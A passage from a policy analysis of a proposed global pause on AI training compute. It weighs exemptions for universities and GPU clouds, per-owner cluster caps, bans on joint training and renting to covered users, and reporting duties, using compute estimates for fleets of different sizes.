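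Exemptions could also make a pause easier to agree on. According to Coinlive, the critic who called Buterin's idea naive thought "the chances of a moderate slowdown are slim" without military enforcement. Thousands of universities and companies would have less reason to oppose a pause that spared their machines. Exempting universities and public laboratories would leave only a percent or two of the world's compute outside the pause.

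Some developers of decentralized training have a broader reason to want small owners to keep their access. Lidin and colleagues want to democratize AI development by "reducing dependence on centralized infrastructure". They weren't discussing a pause, but a pause that exempted only the military or a few favored companies would have the opposite effect. Buterin shares that concern, but he would allow no exemptions at all.

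### The case against exemptions

The main objection is that developers could use exempt machines to continue the work the pause was supposed to stop. Epoch AI warns that decentralized projects "put a limit on the scale of models that can be affected by regulation" if enforcement relies on large data centers. Transformer reports that some people worry governments would find it much harder to track who has enough compute to train a frontier model. Exempting small fleets would make tracking harder still, because owners with no duty to register would be hard to find later.

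Google's researchers describe the same possibility as an advantage. Douillard writes that the new method can use spare compute wherever it is, "turning stranded resources into useful capacity". During a pause, exempt chips at scattered sites would be one such resource.

Exemptions could also reduce the time a pause gives society to prepare. Buterin argued that a year of preparation in "wartime mode" could be worth "a hundred years of work under conditions of complacency", in a passage quoted in Windows Central's *Vitalik Buterin proposes a global soft pause button to cut AI*. That value depends on AI not advancing much in the meantime. If exempt owners or their customers kept developing stronger models, society would have less time to prepare than the pause's length suggests.

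These objections apply much more to GPU clouds than to universities. A large cloud could rent 100,000 H100e to one customer, who could match Grok 4 in five months. Universities would have to pool many clusters with different owners and existing users, which would be slow and hard to keep secret. A limited exemption for research institutions is therefore fairly easy to defend, provided it covers only their own research.

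### A cap on cluster size

A cap would limit what any owner could train alone. The table shows the most that a fleet at each cap could do in a two-year pause, at 40 percent utilization.

| Cap per owner | Operations in two years | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 100 H100e | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | About 60% of DeepSeek-R1 |
| 1,000 H100e | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Slightly more than GPT-4 |
| 10,000 H100e | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | Half of Grok 4 |

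A cap of 1,000 H100e would keep every owner far below the current frontier unless algorithms improved very quickly. But owners who trained a model together would get around it, and a limit on network speed might not prevent this. MIRI's draft treaty probably wouldn't have counted the participants in Covenant-72B as one cluster, because they had different owners and needed download speeds of only about half a gigabit per second. Each participant would have exceeded the draft's size limit on its own, but an INTELLECT-1 site with eight H100s would not have.

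A cap would therefore have to come with a ban on joint training. That ban would be hard to enforce because compressed model updates may look like any other encrypted traffic, and finding one participating server wouldn't necessarily reveal the others. Still, a run at GPT-4's scale would probably need thousands of servers, and it would be hard to keep secret among that many owners.

### A ban on renting to covered users

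GPU clouds that are exempt could keep their ordinary customers but stop serving hyperscalers and frontier labs, which used 0.6 to 1.6 million H100e in GPU clouds at the end of 2025. If the clouds had to switch those chips off instead of renting them to others, the exemption would cover 0.5 to 2.2 million H100e, or 2.5 to 11 percent of the world total, compared with 8 to 15 percent otherwise. The exempted compute might then fit within the 10 percent left after a 90 percent cut, although smuggled chips would use up part of that 10 percent.

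The ban would stop the most direct form of displacement but wouldn't restrict new developers. A startup founded by former employees of a frontier lab wouldn't be on the list of covered users, and a well-funded company could afford the $430 million for a 90-day run. Limiting the size of any customer's training run would work better than a list of names. The cloud would then have to add up the customer's use across all its accounts, including those at other clouds, which it can't do without sharing records with its competitors or a regulator.

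### Reporting without shutdown

The lightest option would let small owners keep their chips running but require them to report the chips and any large training runs. This would not help reach a 90 percent target, because the reported chips would still be on. But it would give governments a list of owners to contact if they later needed a deeper cut. No such list exists today for much of the mid-tier.

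Owners of larger fleets should report more often. A fleet of 1,000 H100e would need 19 months to match GPT-4's training compute, so monthly reports would leave plenty of time to act. With 10,000 H100e, a monthly report would arrive about halfway through such a training run. With 100,000, the run could start and finish between two reports, so a fleet of that size would need continuous monitoring or have to shut down along with the hyperscalers.
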